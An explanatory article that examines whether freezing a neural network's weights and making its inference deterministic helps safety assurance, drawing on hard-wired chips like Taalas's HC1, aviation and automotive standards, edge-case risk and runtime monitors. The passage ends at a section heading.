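# Does freezing and determinism make a neural network easier to assure for safety?

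## Frozen weights, deterministic inference and safety assurance

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Inference is the use of the trained network. The computer takes an input, such as a camera image or a sentence, and combines it with the weights through multiplication and addition to produce an output. A frozen model is a trained network whose weights do not change while it is in use. Deterministic inference means running a network so that identical inputs always give identical outputs, bit for bit.

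A manufacturer who puts a neural network into a car's braking system or an industrial robot has to show that the result is safe. Freezing and determinism seem to help, because customers get the same network that engineers tested, and engineers can reproduce a failure on the test bench. But the network can still be consistently wrong, and engineers can't repair it while it stays frozen. How much the two properties help depends on what stays fixed, which kind of determinism the system has, and what kind of failure the manufacturer is worried about.

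### Degrees of freezing

The weakest form of freezing is a rule that the network does not learn in service. Training ends before release, and after that the software only reads the weights. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mutable Inference* that inference chips are built on this assumption. Designers can instead let the network keep learning. Gao and colleagues study inference-time learning, in which a language model trains on the text it is processing. Their main test model has 32 layers and processes text in chunks of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). After each chunk, the computer adjusts only some of the weights in the last eight layers. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, this lowers perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11.26 to 10.87.

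That is a modest gain, and the technique makes safety assessment harder because two copies of the same product no longer hold the same weights once they have processed different documents. A test of one is therefore not strictly a test of the other. The extra hardware would not rule the technique out, since the chip design that Gao and colleagues propose for it adds only 1.5% to the area of the processor core.

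Even if a network is barred from learning, somebody could still replace its weight file. Locked storage prevents this, or at least limits who can do it. The manufacturer digitally signs the weights with a secret key, and at start-up a small protected circuit, the root of trust, checks the signature and blocks any weights that fail. This protection matters to carmakers. Martinez-Asensio (2026) argues in *Automotive silicon in the era of AI, functional safety, and cybersecurity* that the safety of a connected vehicle depends on resistance to malicious interference as well as on protection against hardware faults. Suppliers already sell roots of trust designed to automotive safety rules, such as the one described in Siemens' *Rambus RT-640 road to ISO 26262 certification*. Signed storage freezes the model for everyone except the holder of the key, who can still sign and ship a new version. This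 preserves patchability, the manufacturer's ability to correct the system after it has entered service.

Weights can also be hard-wired into the physical layout of a chip, so that changing them requires a new chip. This appeals to chip designers because it is efficient. A circuit that multiplies by one fixed number is smaller than a general multiplier and does not have to fetch that number from memory. In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li (2025) proposes writing the weights of a language model into the metal wiring of a cheap chip for consumer devices, while an ordinary processor manages the changing data. In a prototype on reprogrammable hardware, using multipliers with fixed constants reduced the logic needed by a factor of 1.81. Li projects a cost of $165 per chip for a model with seven billion weights, at volumes above 100,000. *HaShiFlex* (2025) applies the idea to image recognition.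 It restricts the hard-wired weights to powers of two, so that multiplying only requires shifting binary digits, and it allows some fine-tuning, or further training to adapt a finished network.

Large language models are harder to hardwire into a chip. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that a straightforward attempt would need more than 200 sets of photomasks, the stencils used to print a chip's layers. Developers also replace their models so often that they would soon have to pay for new masks. The paper proposes a way to embed the weights that needs far fewer masks.

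### The HC1 chip

A commercial example of hard-wired weights has existed since early 2026. The Toronto start-up Taalas built a chip called HC1 around Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights that Meta had published for anyone to download. Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, explains that the company compressed the weights into a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and concedes that the model loses some quality compared with versions on graphics processors. (For assurance purposes this already matters a little. The compressed network is a different function from the one Meta published, and test results for the original do not automatically carry over.)

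Taalas stores a model's weights in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes when it makes the chip. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, a new model requires changes to only two metal layers of the design. Taalas says it takes about two months to turn a new set of weights into a working chip.

Only part of HC1 is frozen. Besides its read-only memory, the chip has ordinary rewritable memory, which holds the text of the current session in processed form and low-rank adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights. Where the original network multiplies an input *x* by a large table of weights *W*, the adapted network computes *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*), where *A* and *B* are two thin tables that engineers train afterwards. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter in which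 *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns adds 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. Even so small an adapter can change a model's behaviour substantially, since developers use adapters to make a general model act differently. Anyone who wants to call a product built on HC1 a frozen model therefore has to lock the adapter memory as well.

Taalas marketed the chip on speed and cost. Bajic claims that it generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, at a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power, but never mentions safety. Taalas intended the chip for data centres, heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reported. AMD (2026) also gave performance and efficiency as its reasons when it announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD completed the purchase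 on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions.

The safety argument for hard-wiring a network's weights comes from outside the companies that make the chips, and there is no public sign that Taalas, AMD or anybody else has sought a safety certificate for HC1 or another such chip. Expedera (2024) did announce a certificate for its neural processing unit, a circuit design that other firms build into their chips, at level B of the automotive scale that runs from A to D. Such a certificate covers how the circuit copes with faults, not whether a network running on it can recognise a pedestrian. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* speculates about hard-wired models in robots and future cars, but describes HC1 as a demonstration product.

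### Four meanings of determinism

People who call an AI system deterministic may have any of four properties in mind:

- No learning in service. The weights are the same on every run.
- No random sampling. A generative model, meaning a network that produces open-ended output such as text, images or planned trajectories, typically computes a probability for each possible next piece of output, and the software then draws one by lot. Without sampling, the software follows a fixed rule, such as always taking the most probable piece.
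- Bit-for-bit repeatability. An identical input always gives an identical output. This is deterministic inference in the strict sense. Parallel processors can break it, because they may add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently.
- Bounded timing. There is a guaranteed upper limit on how long each run takes. Engineers call this timing determinism.

Freezing a network's weights does not guarantee deterministic inference, though the two are easy to conflate. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a NASA Ames Research Center study of aircraft systems, Pai (2025) calls a model static if it does not continue to learn in use, and describes static models as deterministic because the same input always produces the same response. This is true of the network as a mathematical function, but a real processor computes an approximation to that function,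 and the approximation can vary from run to run.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. In a driverless warehouse truck, for example, a network scores a hundred candidate paths and the software then selects one. Suppose the weights never change, but the software picks a path at random in proportion to the scores, on a graphics processor shared with other programs. The truck does not learn in service, but the random choice varies, the scores vary in their last digits, and the path may arrive late when the processor is busy. If the software instead always takes the top-scoring path, but the network retrains itself after every trip, the random sampling is gone, but the truck now learns in service and its scores and timing can still vary.

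A truck that learns and samples can still be repeatable if its processor has a fixed order of operations and it uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that produces the same "random" sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If a log records the starting weights, the seed and every camera frame, engineers can replay a whole shift and recover each path exactly, even though nothing guaranteed that the paths would arrive on time. (This counts the weights and the seed as part of the input. If the input is the camera frame alone, a truck that learns cannot be repeatable.) Finally, engineers can bound the truck's timing by reserving a processor for the planner and capping the work in each run so that it always finishes within, say, 50 milliseconds. The truck may still learn, round differently from run to run and use physical noise to sample its paths.

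Some hardware makers design for predictable timing. On NVIDIA's LPU, a processor for language models, software explicitly schedules each movement of data, whereas conventional chips leave such decisions to built-in rules of thumb. NVIDIA promises that this gives "predictable throughput". A guaranteed time limit is a stronger claim, and someone has to establish it for the complete system, including its sensors and control software.

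### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some risk remains, and the manufacturer has to justify its size. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, sets a tolerable level of risk for each, and uses those levels to set requirements for individual components. It then gives evidence that the components meet the requirements. This evidence may be tests, operating records or formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a network meets a property for every input in a stated set. The program that produces the proof, called a verifier, must be sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true. If the system changes later, the manufacturer has to renew the safety case, which is called re-assurance.

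Pai works through the first part of such an argument for an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a network detects No Entry signs in camera images, and the system alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches a restricted area. Since the pilots also watch for signs, a lost alert counts as a minor event, which aviation rules allow with a probability of up to one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a hazard, to allocate a probability of four in 10,000 per flight to signs missed by the network. An average flight meets two signs, so Pai halves the figure to two in 10,000 per sign. The camera supplies twelve images in the time available for a warning, and the software confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. An engineer can use these figures to calculate how often the network may miss a sign in a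 single image, which a general accuracy score would not show.

The "stated use" needs as much care as the numbers. Its core is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. An automated car's ODD might be motorway driving in daylight, below a certain speed and without snow. Pai treats the ODD as a description of the network's possible inputs, and holds that a good one also describes how often each kind occurs.

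### Three kinds of failure

Random hardware faults occur unpredictably, such as when a transistor wears out or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Engineers can estimate how often these faults happen and add spare components or error checks. Freezing weights by policy does not protect against these faults, since a flipped bit can alter a stored weight even if the software never changes it. Hard-wiring the weights prevents this, but bit flips can still corrupt intermediate results in the chip's rewritable memory.

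Systematic design faults are mistakes in a specification, a circuit or a program. Every copy of the product contains the mistake, and the same conditions trigger it each time. Pai explains that because programs do not wear out, aviation practice avoids assigning failure probabilities to software. Instead, development must be more rigorous when the consequences of a failure would be more severe.

A functional insufficiency is a hazard that arises because the system, working as built, is not good enough for the situation. In the aircraft example, a flipped bit that corrupts an image is a random hardware fault, and a programming error that swaps the red and blue channels is a systematic design fault. If the network misses a No Entry sign half covered by snow, although the hardware and code work as intended, the cause is a functional insufficiency.

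Standards bodies have divided the field along roughly these lines:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in industry, and it grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), as Texas Instruments' *Functional safety* notes.
- ISO 26262 is the counterpart for road vehicles, with levels of its own (ASIL), and addresses hazards from hardware and software failures, in the summary of Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Functional Safety for Automotive Vision Processors*.
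- ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies in vehicle functions that depend on a correct picture of the surroundings, such as emergency braking and automated driving.
- ISO/PAS 8800, which is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report with guidance on AI in safety functions in any industry, which sorts cases by how the system uses the AI and by how well existing standards fit the technology.

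ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document focuses on helping each project build its own assurance argument.

The errors of a frozen network do not fit neatly into the older scheme, in which hardware has failure rates and software has none. As Pai observes, a static model is systematically right or wrong: an input that produces a wrong answer today will produce the same wrong answer tomorrow. It also means that twelve images of one snowy sign are worth less than twelve independent looks, because a network that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next, nearly identical one. Yet the inputs themselves arrive with a certain frequency, and this gives the network a failure probability after all. Pai defines it as

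P(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) · P(*x*),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs *x*, P(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs, and 1(*x*) equals one if the network answers *x* wrongly and zero if it answers correctly. Freezing the weights fixes every 1(*x*), given deterministic inference, and has no influence on P(*x*).

Suppose a detector misses every snow-covered sign and no others. At an airport where snow covers one in 10,000 of the signs an aircraft meets, its failure probability is one in 10,000, within Pai's budget of two in 10,000. At an airport where snow covers one sign in 100, the same detector's failure probability is fifty times the budget. The manufacturer could exclude snow from the ODD, but then something has to recognise snow and tell the crew not to rely on the alerts. This could be a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the network's inputs or outputs in service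 and triggers a safe response. That component would need its own safety argument.

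## The case for freezing and determinism

With frozen weights, a detector stays the same over time and in every aircraft that carries it, even if it misses every snow-covered sign. The case for freezing and determinism rests on this constancy. Engineers can test only a sample of inputs on a few copies before release, and they must argue from those results that thousands of copies will be safe over years of service. Some steps of this argument require frozen weights and others require deterministic inference. Protection against tampering also requires a lock.

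### From the test bench to service

A test result is evidence about the network that was tested. Pai's budget for the airport sign detector allows two missed signs in 10,000. If engineers test the detector on 15,000 signs, drawn independently and at random from those that aircraft actually encounter, and it misses none, they can be fairly confident that it is within the budget. A detector that missed two signs in 10,000 on average would have about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.9998^15,000). If somebody then retrains the network, the calculation still holds for the old version, but that version is no longer in use on the aircraft.

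Using test results to estimate a deployed network's miss rate assumes that the tested and deployed weights are identical, and freezing keeps them identical. Determinism isn't necessary for this estimate, because a network whose answers vary slightly from run to run still has an average miss rate, which the same test estimates.

Identical weights do not guarantee an identical product, however. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out that engineers train networks on powerful computers, with software that may not suit an aircraft, and that moving a network to a small onboard processor can introduce subtle discrepancies. Engineers should therefore freeze and test the finished build on the hardware that will run it, after any compression of the kind Taalas applied to the model in HC1.

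Replaying a failure depends much more on determinism. Suppose an automated car brakes hard on an empty road. If the car logged its camera frames, engineers can feed them to the same network on the bench, and deterministic inference will reproduce the braking command. They can then change one thing at a time, such as masking a shadow or lowering the brightness, and any change that stops the braking is a clue to the cause. Without determinism, the network's outputs can vary in their last digits. It might score the phantom obstacle at 0.5001 on the road and 0.4999 on the bench, and if the car brakes at 0.5, the failure won't recur. If the braking stops just after someone masks the shadow, engineers can't tell whether the masking or the rounding stopped it.

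Replaying a failure requires a complete log, including anything the system remembers from one frame to the next. Freezing helps with replay less than one might expect, because a manufacturer that updates its network every week can archive each version and replay the failure on the one that was running. Learning in service makes replay hard, since every copy would have to keep a history of its own weights.

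Bezzecchi and colleagues add that if developers document the whole path from raw data to finished model, engineers can trace an anomaly back to its root cause. That is optimistic for some faults. Engineers can establish by replay that the shadow triggers the braking, but they may never learn why, because people can't read a network's weights as they read source code.

A regression test checks that after one part of a system changes, the rest still works as before. Suppose a supplier replaces the camera software and leaves the network alone. Engineers run thousands of stored images through the system and compare the outputs with the old ones. If inference is deterministic, the outputs should match exactly, and a single differing bit means that the change has affected the network. Without determinism, engineers have to accept any output within a tolerance, so they can miss a small but real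 error.

This step needs both properties, because retraining changes so many outputs that the stored answers stop being a useful reference. The step also checks only whether outputs match the earlier ones, so a detector that missed the snowy sign last year passes this year if it misses the sign again. A new processor can be deterministic and still round differently from the old one, so a mismatch after a change of processor is not necessarily a fault.

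Freezing a network is enough to rule out drift through learning in service, provided that nothing writes to the weights or to any adapter that modifies them. A network that keeps learning can get worse as well as better, so the manufacturer would have to keep testing every copy. Determinism does not prevent this drift, because a system can learn the wrong thing in a repeatable way.

Freezing a network also spreads the work of assuring it over all its later use, and that work can be heavy even for a modest function. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart describe a hypothetical network that locates the receiving aircraft in camera images during air-to-air refuelling. Its failure would have only minor safety consequences. Even so, engineers have to split most of its data sets equally among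 four lighting conditions, and in fixed proportions among images of F-15s, F-16s, both and neither. They have to generate synthetic images because the real ones don't cover all the operating conditions. They also need separate test sets to check the network's performance on unseen images, its robustness and its estimates of its own uncertainty.

Once a network is frozen, the results of analysing it hold for every copy with the same weights, but any fault the analysis missed is also in every copy. A formal proof would likewise apply to every copy, though it also requires the processor to compute what the verifier assumed, which depends on determinism.

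Finally, locked weights are harder to tamper with. An attacker who can write to a car's storage could install a network that ignores stop signs. Signed storage prevents this unless the attacker has the key, and hard-wired weights prevent it even then. The case for freezing assumes that nobody can replace the weights, and only such a lock ensures that. Locking the weights doesn't stop an attacker from altering what the camera sees. Fixed weights make that attack easier, because someone who buys one car can practice on the same network that all the others use.

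### Frozen networks in aviation

Aviation has acted on this view. The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 that is drafting a standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labelled with the correct answer, and only if the network doesn't adapt afterwards. Aviation grades the rigour of development by assurance level, with level A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and the draft goes no higher than level C. Freezing a network is therefore not enough to get it approved for the most critical functions.

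SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains the drafting committee's reasoning. In conventional avionics, people write the requirements and design the software, and they can trace the source code back to the requirements. When a machine derives the design from data, people can't directly understand the result or trace the low-level design back to the function's purpose. The committee therefore limited the other unknowns. It permitted only offline supervised learning, which "limits risk by preventing online learning", and set a ceiling at level C to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

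The drafters also hold that a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. That verdict makes sense only for a model that doesn't change, since a network that keeps learning could be correct at first and incorrect later. Freezing also has a practical benefit. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, the committee could leave the existing standards for avionics software and hardware unchanged and apply them to the implementation of the finished network, so the new standard would only have to cover the learning.

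Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA (2024) drew the same boundary in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, where they concentrate on static networks trained offline with supervised learning. They want evidence that the network performs as required during development, when training is complete, and after engineers have converted it into the executable form that goes into the aircraft. Engineers would then check at each conversion that the deployed item is the same as the tested one, instead of assuming it. Agogino and colleagues leave open how much evidence would be enough.

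The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI and plans to approve learned AI first. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a calculation that needs much more computing. Collins submitted the network's design, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. The function is rated level D, near the bottom of the scale, because the pilot makes the decision, but the FAA still did not relax the usual requirements for the network. Frozen weights seem to be a condition for initial approval, but they have not reduced the evidence required.

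Determinism plays a much smaller part than freezing does. The scope that the drafters presented to the FAA requires a non-adaptive network but not bit-for-bit repeatability. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", without specifying which kind of determinism they lack. Bezzecchi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable and that similar inputs get consistent responses. Aviation's draft also offers little support for the argument from tampering, because SAE International & EUROCAE put information security outside the scope of the first issue.

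The standard is late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the draft focuses more on the development process than on evaluation of the deployed item. The FAA would like to see measurements of the trained model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. If anything, this strengthens the case for freezing, because such measurements go out of date as soon as the weights change.

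### EASA's concept papers

The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, publishes non-binding concept papers to show manufacturers what it is likely to ask of them. Issue 02, from March 2024, applies to offline learning in which the model is "frozen" at the time of approval. It excludes online learning and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA also said it would initially accept no machine learning at levels A or B.

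In June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge). It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). According to a summary on a personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal also allows ready-made language models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be.

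EASA can allow reinforcement learning and still require frozen weights, because the learning does not have to happen in service. A developer can train a network by trial and error in a simulator, then freeze the weights before anyone approves them. Issue 02 excluded reinforcement learning and online learning separately, so EASA can lift the first exclusion and keep the second.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that, for now, certified systems may not keep learning in service. Developers are to retrain offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change, while systems in service are monitored for deviations in performance. EASA was discussing NPA 2025-07, the proposed rules it is drafting in parallel with Issue 03. Its announcement of Issue 03 doesn't mention learning in service.

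Neither text is final. Consultation on Issue 03 ran until 12 August 2026, and in early December EASA still labelled it "Proposed". The comment period for the draft rules closed in March, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. It also reported that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

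### The comparison with patched software

An obvious objection to freezing is that manufacturers often patch conventional software, including software in cars and aircraft, and authorities continue to certify it. If a braking controller can change every few months and remain certified, it is hard to see why a neural network should have to be frozen.

The reply is that engineers can usually work out what a conventional patch touches. Imagine a fix to a branch of the braking software that runs only below 10 km/h. Engineers can read the code, identify the requirement it serves, and show that the instructions for higher speeds are the same as before. They retest the low-speed behaviour thoroughly and the rest more lightly. (Conventional programs have hidden connections as well, and this kind of analysis sometimes misses one, but at least there is something to analyse.)

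A network has no such branch. If a weight multiplies an incoming value *h* and retraining changes that weight by *δ*, the sum it feeds into changes by *δh* on every input for which *h* is not zero. Retraining typically changes many weights at once, so an update that teaches the detector to recognise snow-covered signs may also change how it responds to clean ones. Because requirements are not attached to particular weights, an engineer cannot use them to work out where to look for such changes. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, among other things.

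Test coverage, one of the usual safeguards for critical software, also fails for neural networks. Coverage is the share of the code that tests have exercised, and testers treat low coverage as a sign that they have missed something. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. After an update, then, engineers can neither limit retesting to the part that changed nor use coverage to judge when they have tested enough.

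This is a good reply, but it justifies re-assurance after every update, not a ban on updates. Agogino and colleagues accept this in a footnote, where they explain that when data from service show that a model needs modifying, developers train a new static model offline to replace it. EASA's controlled changes have the same effect. Aviation has adopted a succession of frozen models, each with its own evidence, and a no-learning policy with signed storage is enough to provide that. Hard-wired weights, which only a new chip can change, go further than these regulators have asked.

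## The case that unfamiliar inputs are the main risk

Some safety researchers think the main danger of machine learning comes from situations a network never learned to handle, such as a sign covered in snow. If they are right, freezing and determinism leave that danger unchanged, because the network will repeat its mistake every time.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, calls such situations edge cases. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines them as anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, however common it may be on the road. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or near construction zones. Familiar objects can also combine in unfamiliar ways. If a pedestrian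 rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

Koopman adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an edge case. That goes too far, since networks also get ordinary inputs wrong. Simon Burton, a specialist in automotive safety, gives a more careful account in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022). A trained model has insufficiencies, which may come from limits in its training data or architecture. The inputs that expose them, called triggering conditions, may be unusual or ordinary.

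Software can fail in this way even when its sensors work. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Perfect repeatability would have helped the investigators, but it would not have made the car brake sooner.

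### The heavy tail

Testing can find every kind of dangerous situation before release if there are few enough kinds. Suppose there are ten, and a car meets each of them once per 100,000 km on average, so that it meets a dangerous situation of some kind every 10,000 km. In a test programme of 10 million km, it will meet each kind about 100 times, and engineers can deal with all ten before release.

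Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, and a car meets each once per billion km. The car still meets one every 10,000 km, but the same test programme finds only about 1,000 of them. If engineers fix all of those, the rate falls by about 1%.

Koopman expects public roads to resemble the second case, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and William Widen warn that a substantial risk from such hazards may remain after deployment. How heavy the tail is for a particular vehicle has to be measured, and Koopman offers examples rather than measurements. Test records can give a clue, because if almost every hazard in them is being seen for the first time, most of the risk is probably still unseen.

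The argument is weaker for a machine in a closed hall, such as a warehouse, where the owner can control what enters. Unusual inputs still occur there, but they don't include Halloween costumes or, to take one of Koopman's examples, a stop sign at which cars give way to fighter jets.

### Failure probability without randomness

A deterministic network still has a failure probability, because its inputs arrive more or less at random and some fall in regions where it errs. Pai uses this idea to set a requirement for the airport sign detector. The software confirms a No Entry sign if at least six of the twelve images contain a detection, so the system loses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network had an independent 10% chance of missing the sign in each image, the probability of losing it would be

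P(lost sign) = Σ C(12, *k*) · 0.1^*k* · 0.9^(12−*k*), for *k* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of twelve. The sum is about 0.00005, a quarter of the budget of two in 10,000. Pai therefore requires the network to miss a sign in no more than one image in ten.

But successive images of a sign look alike, so the misses are not independent. Suppose a detector finds nine out of ten signs in every image of them and misses the tenth sign in every image. It also misses 10% of images, but it loses one sign in ten, 500 times the budget. It gets the same per-image score as a detector whose misses are scattered. Pai acknowledges the problem and assumes independence only to set the requirements. To verify that the component meets them, engineers have to use realistic, correlated image sequences.

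Pai calculates that at least 26,393 independent images are needed to be 99.9% confident that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one. This holds only if the images are representative of what the aircraft will encounter, and a larger sample does not make up for a missing condition such as snow.

Burton and Herd describe the same difficulty for cars in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). In slightly simplified notation, they count a system as acceptably safe if

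P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*.

Here *A* means that the assumptions about the operating conditions hold, *G* means that the network's output meets its safety requirements, and *AC* is the minimum acceptable probability. The left-hand side depends on how often each input occurs in reality. Nobody can know this exactly for a task as complex as driving, so engineers estimate it from samples, which leaves some error.

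The gap can also widen after release. Pai notes that even a frozen detector's miss probability may change if the mix of inputs drifts. For example, an airport might get snowier winters or put up signs of a new design.

### Common failures of identical copies

Engineers often protect a system against unreliable parts by duplicating them. If two channels each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if the channels are identical deterministic copies of a network and receive the same image, they make the same errors, so they still fail together once in 1,000 demands.

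Running two copies of a deterministic network helps detect random hardware faults but not functional insufficiencies. A stray particle is unlikely to flip the same bit in both copies, so a simple comparison circuit can treat any difference between their outputs as a fault. When a wrong answer comes from a functional insufficiency, both copies produce it, and the circuit finds no difference.

Using two different networks helps, though usually by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that each network fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and that neither fails on the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands overall, and multiplying those rates predicts that both fail together once in a million. But even if their failures on the hard inputs are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10), a hundred times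 as often as predicted. The same inputs may well be hard for networks that learned from similar data. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that engineers cannot validate a claim that failures are independent. To check a rate of one in a million directly, engineers would need millions of realistic demands, and they usually rely on independence to avoid running so many.

A fleet of identical cars runs thousands of copies of the same network. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of meeting a scene that the network misreads. On average, ten cars a day go wrong, and if they meet these scenes independently, the daily number will almost always be between one and twenty. Now suppose the scenes come from events that affect the whole fleet at once, on one day in 1,000. All 10,000 cars go wrong on that day, and none do on the other 999. The average is the same, but no emergency service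 or control room could cope with 10,000 failures in one day.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. Koopman gives the example of a power cut, which can expose many robotaxis to edge cases at the same time. It would confuse human drivers too, but they would not all make the same mistake.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the vehicle standard for functional insufficiencies, sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For an automatic emergency brake, the four areas might contain scenarios like these:

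| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | The car ahead brakes in daylight, and tests show that the system responds in time |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Low sun dazzles the camera, and tests show that the system responds late |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The network misses a pedestrian in a bulky costume, which no test included |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | The network detects an odd-looking trailer, which no test included |

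The aim is to shrink the second and third areas. Engineers find unknown scenarios through analysis, testing and monitoring of cars in service. They can make a hazardous scenario safe by improving the network or adding a safeguard, or exclude it from the ODD.

Freezing a network does not move any scenario from one area to another, because it gives engineers no new information and does not change the network's outputs. Determinism helps only after engineers have discovered that the network misses the costumed pedestrian. They can then reproduce the miss and confirm what triggers it.

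Defenders of freezing can fairly reply that it also keeps safe scenarios from becoming unsafe. Retraining on costumes, for example, might make the brake respond late to an ordinary car ahead. But freezing does not reduce the risk from the third area, which this view regards as the largest.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Koopman warns that retraining, the usual response to a newly discovered edge case, may not work. He cites a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving, because developers may struggle to find the data that will correct an unwanted behavior.

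Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, prefer to rely less on the network. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes, since nobody knows exactly how they work, and put an external guard on them while they run. They call this "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". The guard may be conventional software, which engineers can assure because they know how it works.

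In a typical design, the network proposes an action and a runtime monitor checks either the proposal or the conditions. If the check fails, a simple fallback controller takes over and brings the machine to a safe state. If the network errs once in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, a dangerous action gets through once in a million demands. The monitor's miss rate has to hold for the inputs on which the network errs. If the network fails in snow, a monitor that works well on average but also fails in snow adds little protection.

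The design works best when the monitor can check something simpler than what the network has to work out. In the driverless warehouse truck, a laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest object ahead, and the monitor can compare it with the stopping distance,

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs 2.6 metres. If anything is closer than that, the fallback controller brakes. The monitor doesn't need to know whether the object is a pallet or a person in a costume, and its program is short enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A similar monitor for the taxiing aircraft could compare its satellite position with a map of restricted areas, without reading any signs. Its errors would come from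 bad maps or bad reception, which have little to do with snow on a sign.

### Whether a monitor can recognise the unfamiliar

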